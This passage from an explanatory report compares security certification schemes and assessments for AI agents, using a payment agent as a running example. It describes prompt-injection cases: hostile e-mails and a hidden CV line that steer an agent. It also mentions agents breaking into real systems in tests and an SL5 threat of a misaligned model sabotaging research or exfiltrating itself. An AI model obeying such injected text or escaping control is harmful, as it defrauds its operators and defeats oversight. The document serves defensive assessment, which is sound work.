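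This is stricter than the published threat tables for AI systems, most of which name mitigations without a testable response. But the mapping is complete only for the listed threats. The standard treats the definition of the security problem as "axiomatic", so how the vendor identified those threats is outside its scope. The vendor might have spent several weeks analysing a careful diagram or held one short meeting. A Protection Profile can help because other people have already considered the threats, though they may have missed some too.

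The finished argument is again conditional. Let *F* mean that the target meets its functional requirements, *S* that the evaluation satisfies the assurance requirements, and *E* that the environment achieves its objectives:

*F* and *S* and *E* ⇒ there is assurance that the target and its environment counter every listed threat

A threat table supports a similar claim. The evaluation adds independent evidence for *F*, and *S* determines how much. Customers are responsible for *E*.

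### Row T1 as a Security Target

Row T1 of the payment agent's table deals with an e-mail that gets the agent to request a false change to a supplier's bank details. The vendor could turn the row into these entries:

| Part of the Security Target | Entry | Addresses | Does the laboratory check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat T1 | An outsider's e-mail causes the agent to request a false change to a supplier's bank details | | It checks that the objectives would counter the threat |
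| Policy P1 | A clerk phones the supplier before confirming a change of bank details | | It checks that the objectives would enforce the policy |
| Assumption A1 | The phone numbers that staff enter belong to the suppliers | | Only for whether it is realistic |
| Target objective O1 | The service changes bank details only after a clerk confirms the change | T1, P1 | Yes |
| Target objective O2 | If the confirmation check is unavailable, the service refuses the change and logs the attempt | T1 | Yes |
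| Environment objective OE1 | Clerks phone the number in the register and record only calls they made | T1, P1 | No |
| Environment objective OE2 | Staff verify each phone number before entering it | A1 | No |

O1 and O2 then become functional requirements. The catalogue entry FIA_UAU.2 requires users to log in before doing anything else, so the service could record which clerk had confirmed a change. An access-control requirement would let clerks, but not the agent, confirm changes. Another entry, FPT_FLS.1, requires a product to "preserve a secure state" during failures that the vendor lists. The vendor would list a crash of the confirmation queue and define the secure state as one with the bank details unchanged. An audit requirement would cover the log.

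The failure mode and required response carry over from the threat table to the Security Target almost unchanged. The finance manager, who owned the row in the table, does not appear in the tested part. The table recorded the residual risk that a clerk might skip the phone call, whereas the Security Target has an objective that clerks make the call, and the evaluation assumes they do. A buyer who skims the Security Target could easily miss that they must ensure clerks make the call.

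The standard forbids a vendor from making assumptions about the target's own behaviour. In the attack tree for the payment agent, the attacker first changed the supplier's phone number by e-mail and then answered the clerk's call. A1 covers only the numbers that staff enter. Whether the service accepts a new number from an e-mail is the target's own behaviour, so the vendor can't cover it with an assumption and would have to extend O1 to contact details or add a separate threat and objective.

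A less careful vendor might add the assumption that the agent sends only genuine requests. The payment service would then not have to counter T1. Evaluators are supposed to notice unrealistic assumptions, but they would need to know about prompt injection to recognise that this one is unrealistic.

A similar difficulty arises when nobody can supply the evidence needed to evaluate a part from another company. The vendor then has to place that part in the environment, with an objective that it works as intended. A language model from an outside supplier could easily end up there. This matters little for T1, because the payment service doesn't trust the agent's requests. But if a product relies on the model itself to resist hidden instructions, only an assumption would cover the main threat.

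### What the laboratory does

The laboratory starts with the Security Target. An evaluator might ask whether O1, O2 and OE1 would together counter T1, and whether the functional requirements cover everything in O1 and O2. Depending on the assurance requirements, the laboratory may also study the product's design and source code, the vendor's records of each version, and the security of its programmers' workplace.

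The evaluator follows the vendor's instructions to put the product in its evaluated configuration, then mostly attempts things the product should refuse. Patel, a former evaluator of network equipment, describes building faulty chains of digital certificates and watching the network traffic to see whether a device rejects them for the right reason. For network devices, the laboratory must use a supporting document from ND iTC (2025), an international technical community. In evaluations that use the older assurance levels, the vendor writes the test plan.

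For T1, the evaluator could use the agent's account both to request a change of bank details and to try to confirm it, then switch off the queue and try again. The bank details should not change in any of these tests. The tests don't involve the language model, so the result should be the same on every run.

*Vulnerability analysis* is more open-ended. The evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, assuming an attacker with a stated *attack potential*, a grade based on resources such as expertise, time and equipment. In evaluations that use Protection Profiles, the evaluator typically searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tests whether they affect the product. The assumed attacker has basic attack potential, meaning limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

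A fraudster needs no more than that to send the e-mail in T1, but the analysis would not cover a gang prepared to spend three months studying the payment service. Higher grades cover stronger attackers, but no instructions can guarantee that an evaluator will find an unknown flaw. The result depends partly on the evaluator's skill and how much time is left.

The laboratory also has to keep evidence for each verdict, so that a sceptical reviewer at the national scheme could reconstruct the test. In Patel's experience, this meant saving screenshots and a recording of the network traffic for each test, and linking them to the exact build and configuration.

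### What a certificate claims

A certificate means only that an accredited laboratory followed the common methodology to examine a specific version and configuration of a product against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the laboratory's work.

The certificate does not claim any of the following:

- The product has no vulnerabilities.
- Parts of the product outside the target are secure.
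- The product is secure with other settings, or in its next version.
- The vendor has listed every important threat.
- The customer's staff and surroundings meet the objectives for the environment.

A product can therefore be certified even though nobody examined the features that customers use most. Catalogues of certified products can hide this, because they often list the commercial product instead of the exact target evaluated.

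According to the Common Criteria, customers should check three things before relying on a result: that the security problem in the Security Target matches their own, that their environment can meet the objectives set for it, and that they follow the vendor's guidance. The manufacturer could probably meet the second condition for T1 by training its clerks. It would still need other evidence about the agent, because the agent might draft a payment for the wrong amount without requesting a change of bank details.

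The standard also accepts that people will probably find new vulnerabilities once a certified product is in use. The vendor can then correct the product or rewrite the Security Target to exclude the vulnerability, though rewriting it doesn't make customers safer. Either change can invalidate the earlier evaluation results.

### Nine classes of failure

Patel's paper sorts recurring failures into nine classes in roughly the order of an evaluation:

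| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The target includes the wrong parts of the product | The vendor includes another company's library but can't get its design documents |
| 2. Protection Profile | The product can't meet the profile the vendor chose | The profile requires local storage for audit records and the device has none |
| 3. Claimed behaviour | The Security Target lists functions the product lacks | The document lists twelve encryption options and the device offers nine |
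| 4. Evidence | Documents or test records don't support the verdict | A version number has no clear link to the software under test |
| 5. Cryptography | The vendor doesn't fully understand components it bought | A chip supplier won't document its source of random numbers |
| 6. Test coverage | Evaluators test less where testing is difficult | A device offers no easy way to start the connections that a test needs |
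| 7. Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a deeper search than the one that took place | Nobody told the evaluator about an outdated library |
| 8. Instructions | Administrators can't reach or keep the evaluated configuration | A security setting disappears after a restart |
| 9. Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | An operator installs a security patch |

If the target is too broad, the vendor has to produce evidence for components it doesn't control, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate omits parts that matter to customers. A vendor can also assign security functions to the environment one at a time. Each decision might be reasonable, such as leaving the payment service's logins to the company's staff directory or its log to another server, but after enough of them there may be little left to evaluate.

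Public documents show that the scope of an evaluation can change while it is under way. One Security Target's revision history shows that the vendor expanded the target in response to the certifier's comments. Another shows that the vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

Patel thinks vendors rarely intend to claim behaviour their product lacks. Someone copies the Security Target from an earlier version of the product, or writes it from a specification sheet instead of the software that goes to the laboratory. Sometimes the function exists, but following the instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration turns it off. The laboratory usually discovers the mismatch midway through testing, when corrections are expensive. The vendor could often have found it earlier by running the published tests itself.

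Evidence from either the vendor or the laboratory can be weak. The vendor may supply a document that explains the product's purpose when the laboratory needs to know how its interfaces behave. The laboratory may have to repeat weeks of recordings because the vendor changed the software during testing.

Refusals are especially hard to document. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows encrypted traffic and then a closed connection, but not the reason. The payment service would have the same problem if it refused a bank change because the request was badly formatted. The register would stay the same and the test might appear to pass, even though the confirmation rule was never tested. Patel recommends that products record the reason for each refusal. The log entry in O2 would be more useful to an evaluator if it included that reason.

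A product begins to drift from its evaluated configuration as soon as the scheme issues the certificate. When a vendor releases a security patch, operators can either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. An administrator may also enable an old encryption option for one customer, or change a setting while fixing a fault and forget to change it back. Nothing alerts operators when the product leaves its evaluated configuration. Patel suggests giving products a command that reports whether they are still in that configuration, and some vendors already offer an automated tool that does this.

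Patel's first-hand evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory under the US scheme between 2019 and 2021. The paper gives no frequencies, so a vendor can't tell whether poor scoping is more common than weak evidence. Patel supports the scope and drift classes mostly with public documents and earlier research, but relies more on personal experience for the accounts of missing behaviour and weak evidence. Readers can't check those accounts against particular evaluations because of client confidentiality.

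The classification is slightly inconsistent too. Patel set out to include only failures that a product team could have prevented, but attributes two of the nine classes, vulnerability analysis and drift, to the way evaluation works. A product team can make these two less serious but can't remove them. The classes are still useful as a checklist for a vendor preparing for its first evaluation.

### Certifying a product that keeps changing

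Drift is likely to be worse for a product that contains an AI model. The supplier of the payment agent's model may replace the model, a programmer may reword the agent's instructions, and the manufacturer may connect another tool. Any of these changes could affect how the agent treats an invoice. If the vendor releases software every week, an evaluation lasting several months will certify a version that is already out of date. With a cloud service, the vendor runs the only deployment and changes it continually, so customers have no evaluated configuration to install.

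Writing requirements for a model is also difficult. An evaluator can check each encryption option on a list, but a model's behaviour is a learned function with no such list. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for a machine-learning classifier should specify.

Suppose the vendor did put the agent inside the target and claimed that no text in an e-mail could make it request a bank change. An evaluator sends 200 hostile e-mails and none succeeds. If each e-mail independently had a 1.5 per cent chance of success, all 200 would still fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't comfortably rule out a success rate of 1.5 per cent, even for attacks like those in the sample. An attacker could also invent a new kind of e-mail, and the next version of the model might respond differently to the same 200 e-mails.

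When a certified product changes, *assurance continuity* can extend its certificate to the updated version without a completely new certification. The Swedish scheme allows this through certificate maintenance or re-evaluation, as described in CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). Under the Japanese scheme, described in IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, maintenance is for changes with only a small impact on security. Larger changes need a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier work. The Japanese scheme also offers re-assessment, in which the laboratory considers newer attacks against an unchanged product.

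These procedures work best when a vendor can show what a change affects. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in the payment service's menu, the vendor can point to the altered line and argue that the confirmation rule is the same. After retraining a model, the vendor has no comparable way to show which behaviour is unchanged. Re-evaluating every new model would be the cautious choice, but the next model might arrive before the laboratory had finished. Patel finds that maintenance is slower than patching even for ordinary software. Certification bodies are working on this, and the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC, 2026) included a talk on practical experience with ISO 9569, a method for managing patches.

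Another option is to certify only the *deterministic* parts, the ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input and state. The Common Criteria already allows a target to be part of a product, so the vendor could certify the payment service without the agent. This approach suits T1 well because the service rejects unconfirmed bank changes whichever model sends the request. The manufacturer could therefore replace the model without changing the certified code.

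This protects only against failures that ordinary code can detect. In T2, a false correction alters an invoice total, and the payment service catches it only if the payment exceeds the matching order. Catching a smaller fraud depends on how well the agent reads the invoice, which the certificate wouldn't cover. The vendor also couldn't advertise the whole payment agent as certified, because the standard forbids presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the entire product.

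Patel mentions a more ambitious alternative, in which a scheme would certify the process that produces each version and examine occasional samples. That could keep up with weekly releases, but customers would no longer know whether anyone had tested the version they were running. No scheme has a workable form of this yet.

Other groups are trying to extend the evaluation methods to the model itself. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes a working group that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, launched in 2025 to adapt Common Criteria methods to products that contain a model. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a modular Protection Profile for machine-learning systems, with conventional penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets.

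Another project aims to grade the attack potential needed to attack deep-learning systems, including language models and agents. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the project's editors are still developing the attack scenarios and may later test their measures on a model target of evaluation. A shared scale would help a laboratory decide how much effort to put into attacking a model. For example, if someone with no special knowledge could write a successful prompt injection in an afternoon, a product vulnerable to it would presumably fail at even the basic grade.

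## Certification schemes for AI systems

A vendor might tell the manufacturer that its payment agent is "certified". That could mean that a laboratory has tested the payment service, an auditor has reviewed how the vendor manages AI, or someone has tested the agent itself by attacking it. Five schemes are likely to come up, and each covers something different.

| | EUCC | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act |
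|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | A product | A company's management of AI | A service company's controls | An AI agent | A high-risk AI system |
| Who writes the requirements? | The European Commission, using the Common Criteria | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | EU legislators; standards bodies add the detail |
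| Who checks? | A laboratory and a certification body | A certification body | A licensed accountant | AIUC and an auditor | The provider, or an outside body for some systems |
| Does it require a threat model? | Yes, in the Security Target | It requires a risk assessment | It requires a risk assessment | Its controls follow public threat catalogues | It requires a risk management system |
| Does anyone run attacks? | Yes | Not as part of the audit | Not necessarily | Yes | The Act doesn't prescribe them |
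| How long does a result last? | Up to five years | Three years, with yearly checks | Usually a new report each year | One year, with quarterly tests | Until the system changes substantially |
| Latest status | In force since February 2025 | In use since December 2023 | New criteria in draft, October 2026 | New certificates in November 2026 | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

EUCC brings the Common Criteria into EU law and replaces the separate national schemes with one certificate that all member states recognise. Its two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", differ mainly in how capable an attacker the evaluator has to imitate. Vendors can't self-declare that their products meet the requirements, and they have to keep monitoring for vulnerabilities after certification. The scheme is voluntary, and its certificates have the same limits as other Common Criteria certificates.

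### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an *AI management system*, the policies, roles and routines a company uses to decide how it will build or use AI and to deal with the risks. Both the manufacturer and the vendor could seek a certificate, because the standard also applies to companies that only use AI.

For row T1, the false change of bank details, an auditor might ask to see the company's risk assessment, find out who owns the risk and check that the owner has reviewed it on schedule. The auditor would not send the agent a hostile e-mail. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its agent obeyed every hidden instruction it read, provided it had identified the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting it. The certificate does, however, avoid the problem of drift, because the management system stays the same when the vendor replaces the model, and a well-run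 system should prompt somebody to test the new model.

Anyone can set up as a certifier, so buyers look for *accreditation*, formal recognition by a separate authority that a certifier is competent and impartial. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The accounting firm Aprio (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited it under ISO/IEC 17021, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems. The standard also bars a certifier from advising a client on the management system it will certify. ANAB didn't write ISO/IEC 42001 and doesn't issue the certificates, so no single organisation controls the whole process.

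In a SOC 2 *attestation*, a licensed accountant gives a professional opinion on a company's claims about its controls. The accountant issues a report rather than a certificate, although vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

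A Type 2 report can cover human behaviour that a Common Criteria evaluation only assumes. Suppose the vendor's staff phone suppliers to confirm changes to their bank details. The accountant could pick 25 changes from the past year and look for a record of each call. This is useful evidence, but if staff had skipped 5 per cent of the calls, a random sample of 25 would include none of the skipped calls about 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). If the manufacturer's clerks make the calls instead, the report would normally list them as the customer's responsibility, and the accountant wouldn't check them.

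The SOC 2 criteria currently contain little about AI. They do require a company to assess its risks, and Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends that companies include AI-specific risks in that assessment. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision that adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and other AI topics (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027.

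According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, as long as they meet the criteria overall. A SOC 2 report written under the new criteria might therefore describe no control against prompt injection, and a buyer would have to read the list of controls to find out.

Accountants also compete for this work. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA seems to share some of this concern. Its Peer Review Board has told reviewers how to identify risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

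### Certifying the agent

AIUC, a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover the behaviour of AI agents themselves. The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, reliability and effects on society. Zeltser notes that the controls map to threats in MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP list.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, AIUC's staff first help the vendor close gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the system for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and invented facts. Finally, an auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard. Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited auditing firms, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter.

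AIUC's quarterly tests come much closer to what the manufacturer wants to know about its agent than a certificate for the vendor's management system would. They also suit software that changes often. If the vendor replaced the model the day after a test, customers might use the new one for three months before AIUC attacked it, but a Common Criteria evaluation of the new version could easily take longer than that.

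The number of tests is harder to interpret. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, says its products went through more than 2,000 test scenarios. If AIUC had divided 2,000 tests evenly among the three products UiPath names and five kinds of problem, each combination would have had about 133 tests. Even if a product passed all 133, its failure rate could be as high as about 2.2 per cent, by the same calculation used for the evaluator's 200 hostile e-mails. UiPath's announcement doesn't give the actual division or any attack success rates.

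Buyers also need to know how many failures a certification scheme allows, and of what kind. *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, claims that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". But hardly any agent built on a language model would resist every attack in thousands of attempts, so a pass presumably allows some failures. One wrong delivery date in 2,000 tests would be acceptable to the manufacturer, but one redirected payment might not be.

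Another problem is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so according to Zeltser the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor of the payment agent could certify a version that reads e-mails but can't request changes to bank details. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He would also look closely at the controls for safety and effects on society, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone.

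Companies have adopted the standard quickly. The certificate holders KPMG lists include the coding tool Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and one of KPMG's own agents. On 18 November, Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, claimed to be the first company of its type to earn the certificate. The manufacturer may soon hear the same claim from companies that want to sell it a payment agent.

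### Would AIUC fail a customer?

AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells the insurance for AI agents that a certificate makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A lenient test could bring in more customers for both the certificate and the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

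AIUC also accredits the auditors. It fully accredited Sensiba after watching it audit Cresta, a customer-service company. By contrast, an auditor that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 answers to an authority with no stake in the standard's sales. AIUC also helps vendors prepare before it tests them, which adds to the conflict of interest because a vendor that fails after following AIUC's advice could reasonably ask for its money back. ISO/IEC 17021 forbids bodies that certify management systems from combining these roles.

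AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and the agent causes an insured loss, AIUC loses money. The rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. Common Criteria laboratories also lack such a stake, since they get their fee whatever happens to the product afterwards.

The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on the amounts. In an invented example, AIUC earns $50,000 from a customer, and passing a weak agent adds a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of leniency is $20,000, so leniency is still profitable. If the added chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $100,000 and AIUC does better by being strict. But if other insurers carry 80 per cent of that claim, AIUC's expected cost falls to $20,000 and leniency is profitable again. The example leaves out damage to AIUC's reputation,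 which could cost more than any single claim. The podcast summary mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London, where several insurers often share a risk, so it would help to know how much of each loss AIUC keeps.

The incentive also applies only to insured losses. If a certified agent sends the manufacturer's money to a thief and the vendor has no policy, or the policy excludes fraud, AIUC pays nothing. Figures on failed certifications and insurance claims would be better evidence of strictness than either side's argument.

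Other companies also have overlapping roles. UiPath helped write the standard that its products then met. Fieldguide (2026) sells a platform that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits, and its own agents are certified. These overlaps are less worrying than AIUC's position, because vendors commonly help write technical standards and neither company decides whether its own product passes.

More established organisations are now involved. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its public registry, and the British standards body BSI offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in a new assurance offering in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. These organisations' involvement may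 bring more outside scrutiny, but Sensiba still called AIUC "the accrediting body" in November.

### The EU AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applications, which would cover the hiring agent that scores CVs, but not software that prepares payments to suppliers.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address several listed attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. Prompt injection, such as a hidden line in a CV instructing the model to approve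 the candidate, fits the last description well, although the article doesn't mention it.

"Resist" is too vague a required response to test. The Act doesn't specify how many hostile CVs a tester should submit or how many may succeed. It may also be unclear what kinds of measures count. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) cites one group of researchers who think Article 15 leaves open whether organisational measures are mandatory, and another who think providers need both organisational and technical measures. For the hiring agent, an organisational measure might be a rule that a recruiter reads every CV with a surprisingly high score.

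Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing the standards for the AI Act, missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft at the end of that year.

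Pötsch reports that ISO/IEC 42001 does not directly address the Act's specific requirements. ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security management standard, is a good foundation for Article 15 but has too little about attacks on AI. Pötsch compared Germany's national information security framework, which is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with what AI systems need. He found that many existing parts still applied, such as those on backups and cloud services, and proposed four new ones on AI governance, data, models and platforms.

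For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity, though the authorities can inspect the documents later. Providers of biometric systems, including those that recognise emotions, can check their own systems if they follow the harmonised standards. Without such standards, they generally need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess systems under the Act. The slow progress on standards therefore affects both who checks the systems and what they check.

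The delay also helped persuade legislators to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If a vendor claims in 2026 to have "AI Act certification" for a hiring agent, it can't be referring to a check that the law already requires.

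A system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme such as EUCC can also be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. If the vendor of the hiring agent left the model outside the evaluated target, the certificate would be little help against the hidden line in the CV.

ETSI, another European standards body, moved faster and published EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It was developed from a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to end of life. Developers and operators must analyse threats, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning, and developers must test systems for security before releasing them. The standard recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

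ETSI's standard requires threat modelling more directly than Article 15 of the AI Act does. However, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act, so a company that follows ETSI's standard doesn't get the Act's presumption of conformity. ETSI doesn't issue certificates either. A vendor can claim to meet the standard, and a customer can ask for the threat analysis and test results to support the claim.

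### A trial on an emotion recognition system

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes how researchers in Austria tried out an AI certification process on a real system. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The questions cover fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

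The system was part of RIOT, an art installation in which viewers watch a film of a riot. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, a small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes accordingly. The team assessed only the part that receives the images and returns the emotions. They chose it partly because the code was public and well documented.

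They started by describing the system and its life cycle, then rated how much harm could result in each of the six areas. Safety and security came out low, because a malfunction wouldn't injure anyone or cost much money. Transparency was also low and the other four areas were medium. To keep the work manageable, the team examined only two of those four in detail:

- **Reliability.** The system worked well enough for its purpose, but the documentation was incomplete and nobody had tested its robustness. The team thought it could pass with improvements.
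- **Fairness.** The documents contained too little analysis of bias. They didn't define a measure of fairness or the groups to compare, so the team couldn't tell whether the system worked equally well for different people. They judged that it could not pass without significant further work.

The trial therefore didn't lead to a certificate. It also provides no evidence about how well the catalogue deals with attacks, because the team decided at the start not to assess security, which was reasonable for an art installation. Much more would be at stake if an employer used the same network to judge job applicants, even though the code would be identical, so a low rating for security applies only to the installation.

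The team also couldn't confirm which trained model the installation had used, because the artists had not disclosed it or the exact emotions it recognised. The team assumed that it was the standard published version with those four emotions, and even a positive result would have depended on that assumption. The developers had moved on years earlier. The lead developer answered questions, but nobody could fill gaps in the documents or fix the problems the team found, which the vendor would do in a normal certification.

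Some of the difficulties came from the catalogue, whose questions are about documentation and never directly address the code. This allows a company to be assessed while keeping its code secret, but a well-written document could hide a fault in the program. The work took a long time because the catalogue was thorough and some questions were almost duplicates. The catalogue also gave little guidance on how to answer. The team thought a more technical catalogue from TÜV Austria, a testing company, might help with this, but TÜV has not published it in full.

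One trial on an abandoned system can't show how the catalogue would work for a company with developers available. Only one team did the assessment, so it is also unclear whether another team would have reached the same conclusions.

### Guidance that certifies nothing

Vendors may also say that they are "aligned with NIST". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives advice on managing AI risks, but Zeltser notes that it has no direct path to certification. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Mondaq's *AI risk meets cyber governance* describes the profile as voluntary for most organisations, though customers and regulators tend to think better of companies that follow such guidance.

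Both documents could help the manufacturer organise its work. But a claim to follow them is a self-declaration, and a particularly loose one, because each company decides for itself how to act on the advice. The manufacturer could ask the vendor to name the parts of the documents it has applied to the payment agent and to show the results.

The draft SL5 standard is far stricter but also certifies nothing so far. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, written for a non-profit task force that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

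The draft has an unusually specific threat model. Its main adversary is a government operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of what is public. This adversary is far more capable than the basic attacker in the Common Criteria.

To stop such an adversary, the draft would have the company cut its most sensitive network off from all outside networks. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief who had defeated every other control would need about 230 days to copy a two-terabyte model. The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list among their open questions. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government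 help.

The threat model includes a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. According to the draft, this is a form of insider threat and many of the same defences should help, but the draft has no controls specific to it yet.

The draft adds to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new. Its physical security rules draw on US government standards for rooms that hold classified information, and they make the company's own chief security officer or site manager the accreditation authority, who approves facilities for use. An independent scheme would need someone outside the company to do this, with enough expertise to judge defences against a foreign intelligence service.

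Many specialists want better methods for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to identify the most important work in AI security. Protocols for these assessments and audits came seventh. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells these services and helped design the interviews. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias, but the exact ranking probably shouldn't carry much weight.

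## Security assessments of running AI systems

Even if the vendor's payment service has a certificate, the manufacturer may have installed it badly. A production security assessment examines the installation itself.

### From scope to retest

The assessors and the manufacturer first agree on which systems the assessors may attack, on which dates, and whom to call if something breaks. A successful attack on the live agent could send real money to the wrong account, so the manufacturer could set up a few fake suppliers whose bank accounts it controls, or let the assessors attack an exact copy of the system. The agent also has to stay away from everyone else's systems, since some AI agents broke into real ones during tests in 2026.

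The assessors then record the running system's model version and the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and compare them with the diagram behind the threat table. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the stage at which a failure appears from the stage at which somebody made it possible. A redirected payment appears while the agent is operating, but the cause may be a permission that a programmer granted months earlier and forgot to remove. Assessors can find that permission without attacking the system.

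After reviewing the code and running their attacks, the assessors look at logging and recovery. They check whether the finance staff can find the e-mail that caused a successful test attack, restore the right account number and stop the payment. The testing laboratory SecureIQLab (2026) has a plan for testing AI firewalls, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, and a product loses marks if it blocks an attack without recording it. Eight of the plan's 32 scenarios check that harmless material gets through. This matters for the payment agent too, because an agent that rejected every invoice would resist every attack but leave legitimate invoices unpaid.

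The assessors report what they found, the company fixes the problems, and the assessors test again. The retest should include variations on the original attacks, in case a programmer has blocked only the exact e-mail in the report.

Companies buy security assessments under several names. In a *penetration test*, the testers look for as many exploitable weaknesses as they can within the scope. In *red teaming*, they pursue a goal as a real adversary would, such as getting $50,000 out of the company, and may be allowed to phone the clerks. For AI models, "red teaming" can also mean any search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In a *code audit*, specialists read the source code, often helped by scanning software. *Continuous monitoring* means watching the live system, with an alarm that might go off if requests to change bank details rose from two a week to forty. It covers the months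 between assessments but can detect an attack only after it has begun.

### Turning row T1 into a test plan

Under row T1, the payment service must refuse unconfirmed changes of bank details, and must also log them when the confirmation check is down. The assessors could turn the row into five tests:

| Test | What the assessors record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the payment service a bank change that nobody has confirmed | Whether the register changes | Pass or fail |
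| Repeat this with the confirmation queue switched off | Whether the register changes and the log has an entry | Pass or fail |
| Try every other function that writes to the register, such as bulk imports | Whether any of them skips the confirmation | Pass or fail for each function |
| Submit false changes on busy afternoons | How often clerks phone the number in the register | A rate for these clerks |
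| Send the agent 300 hostile e-mails | How often it requests a bank change | A rate for these e-mails and this model |

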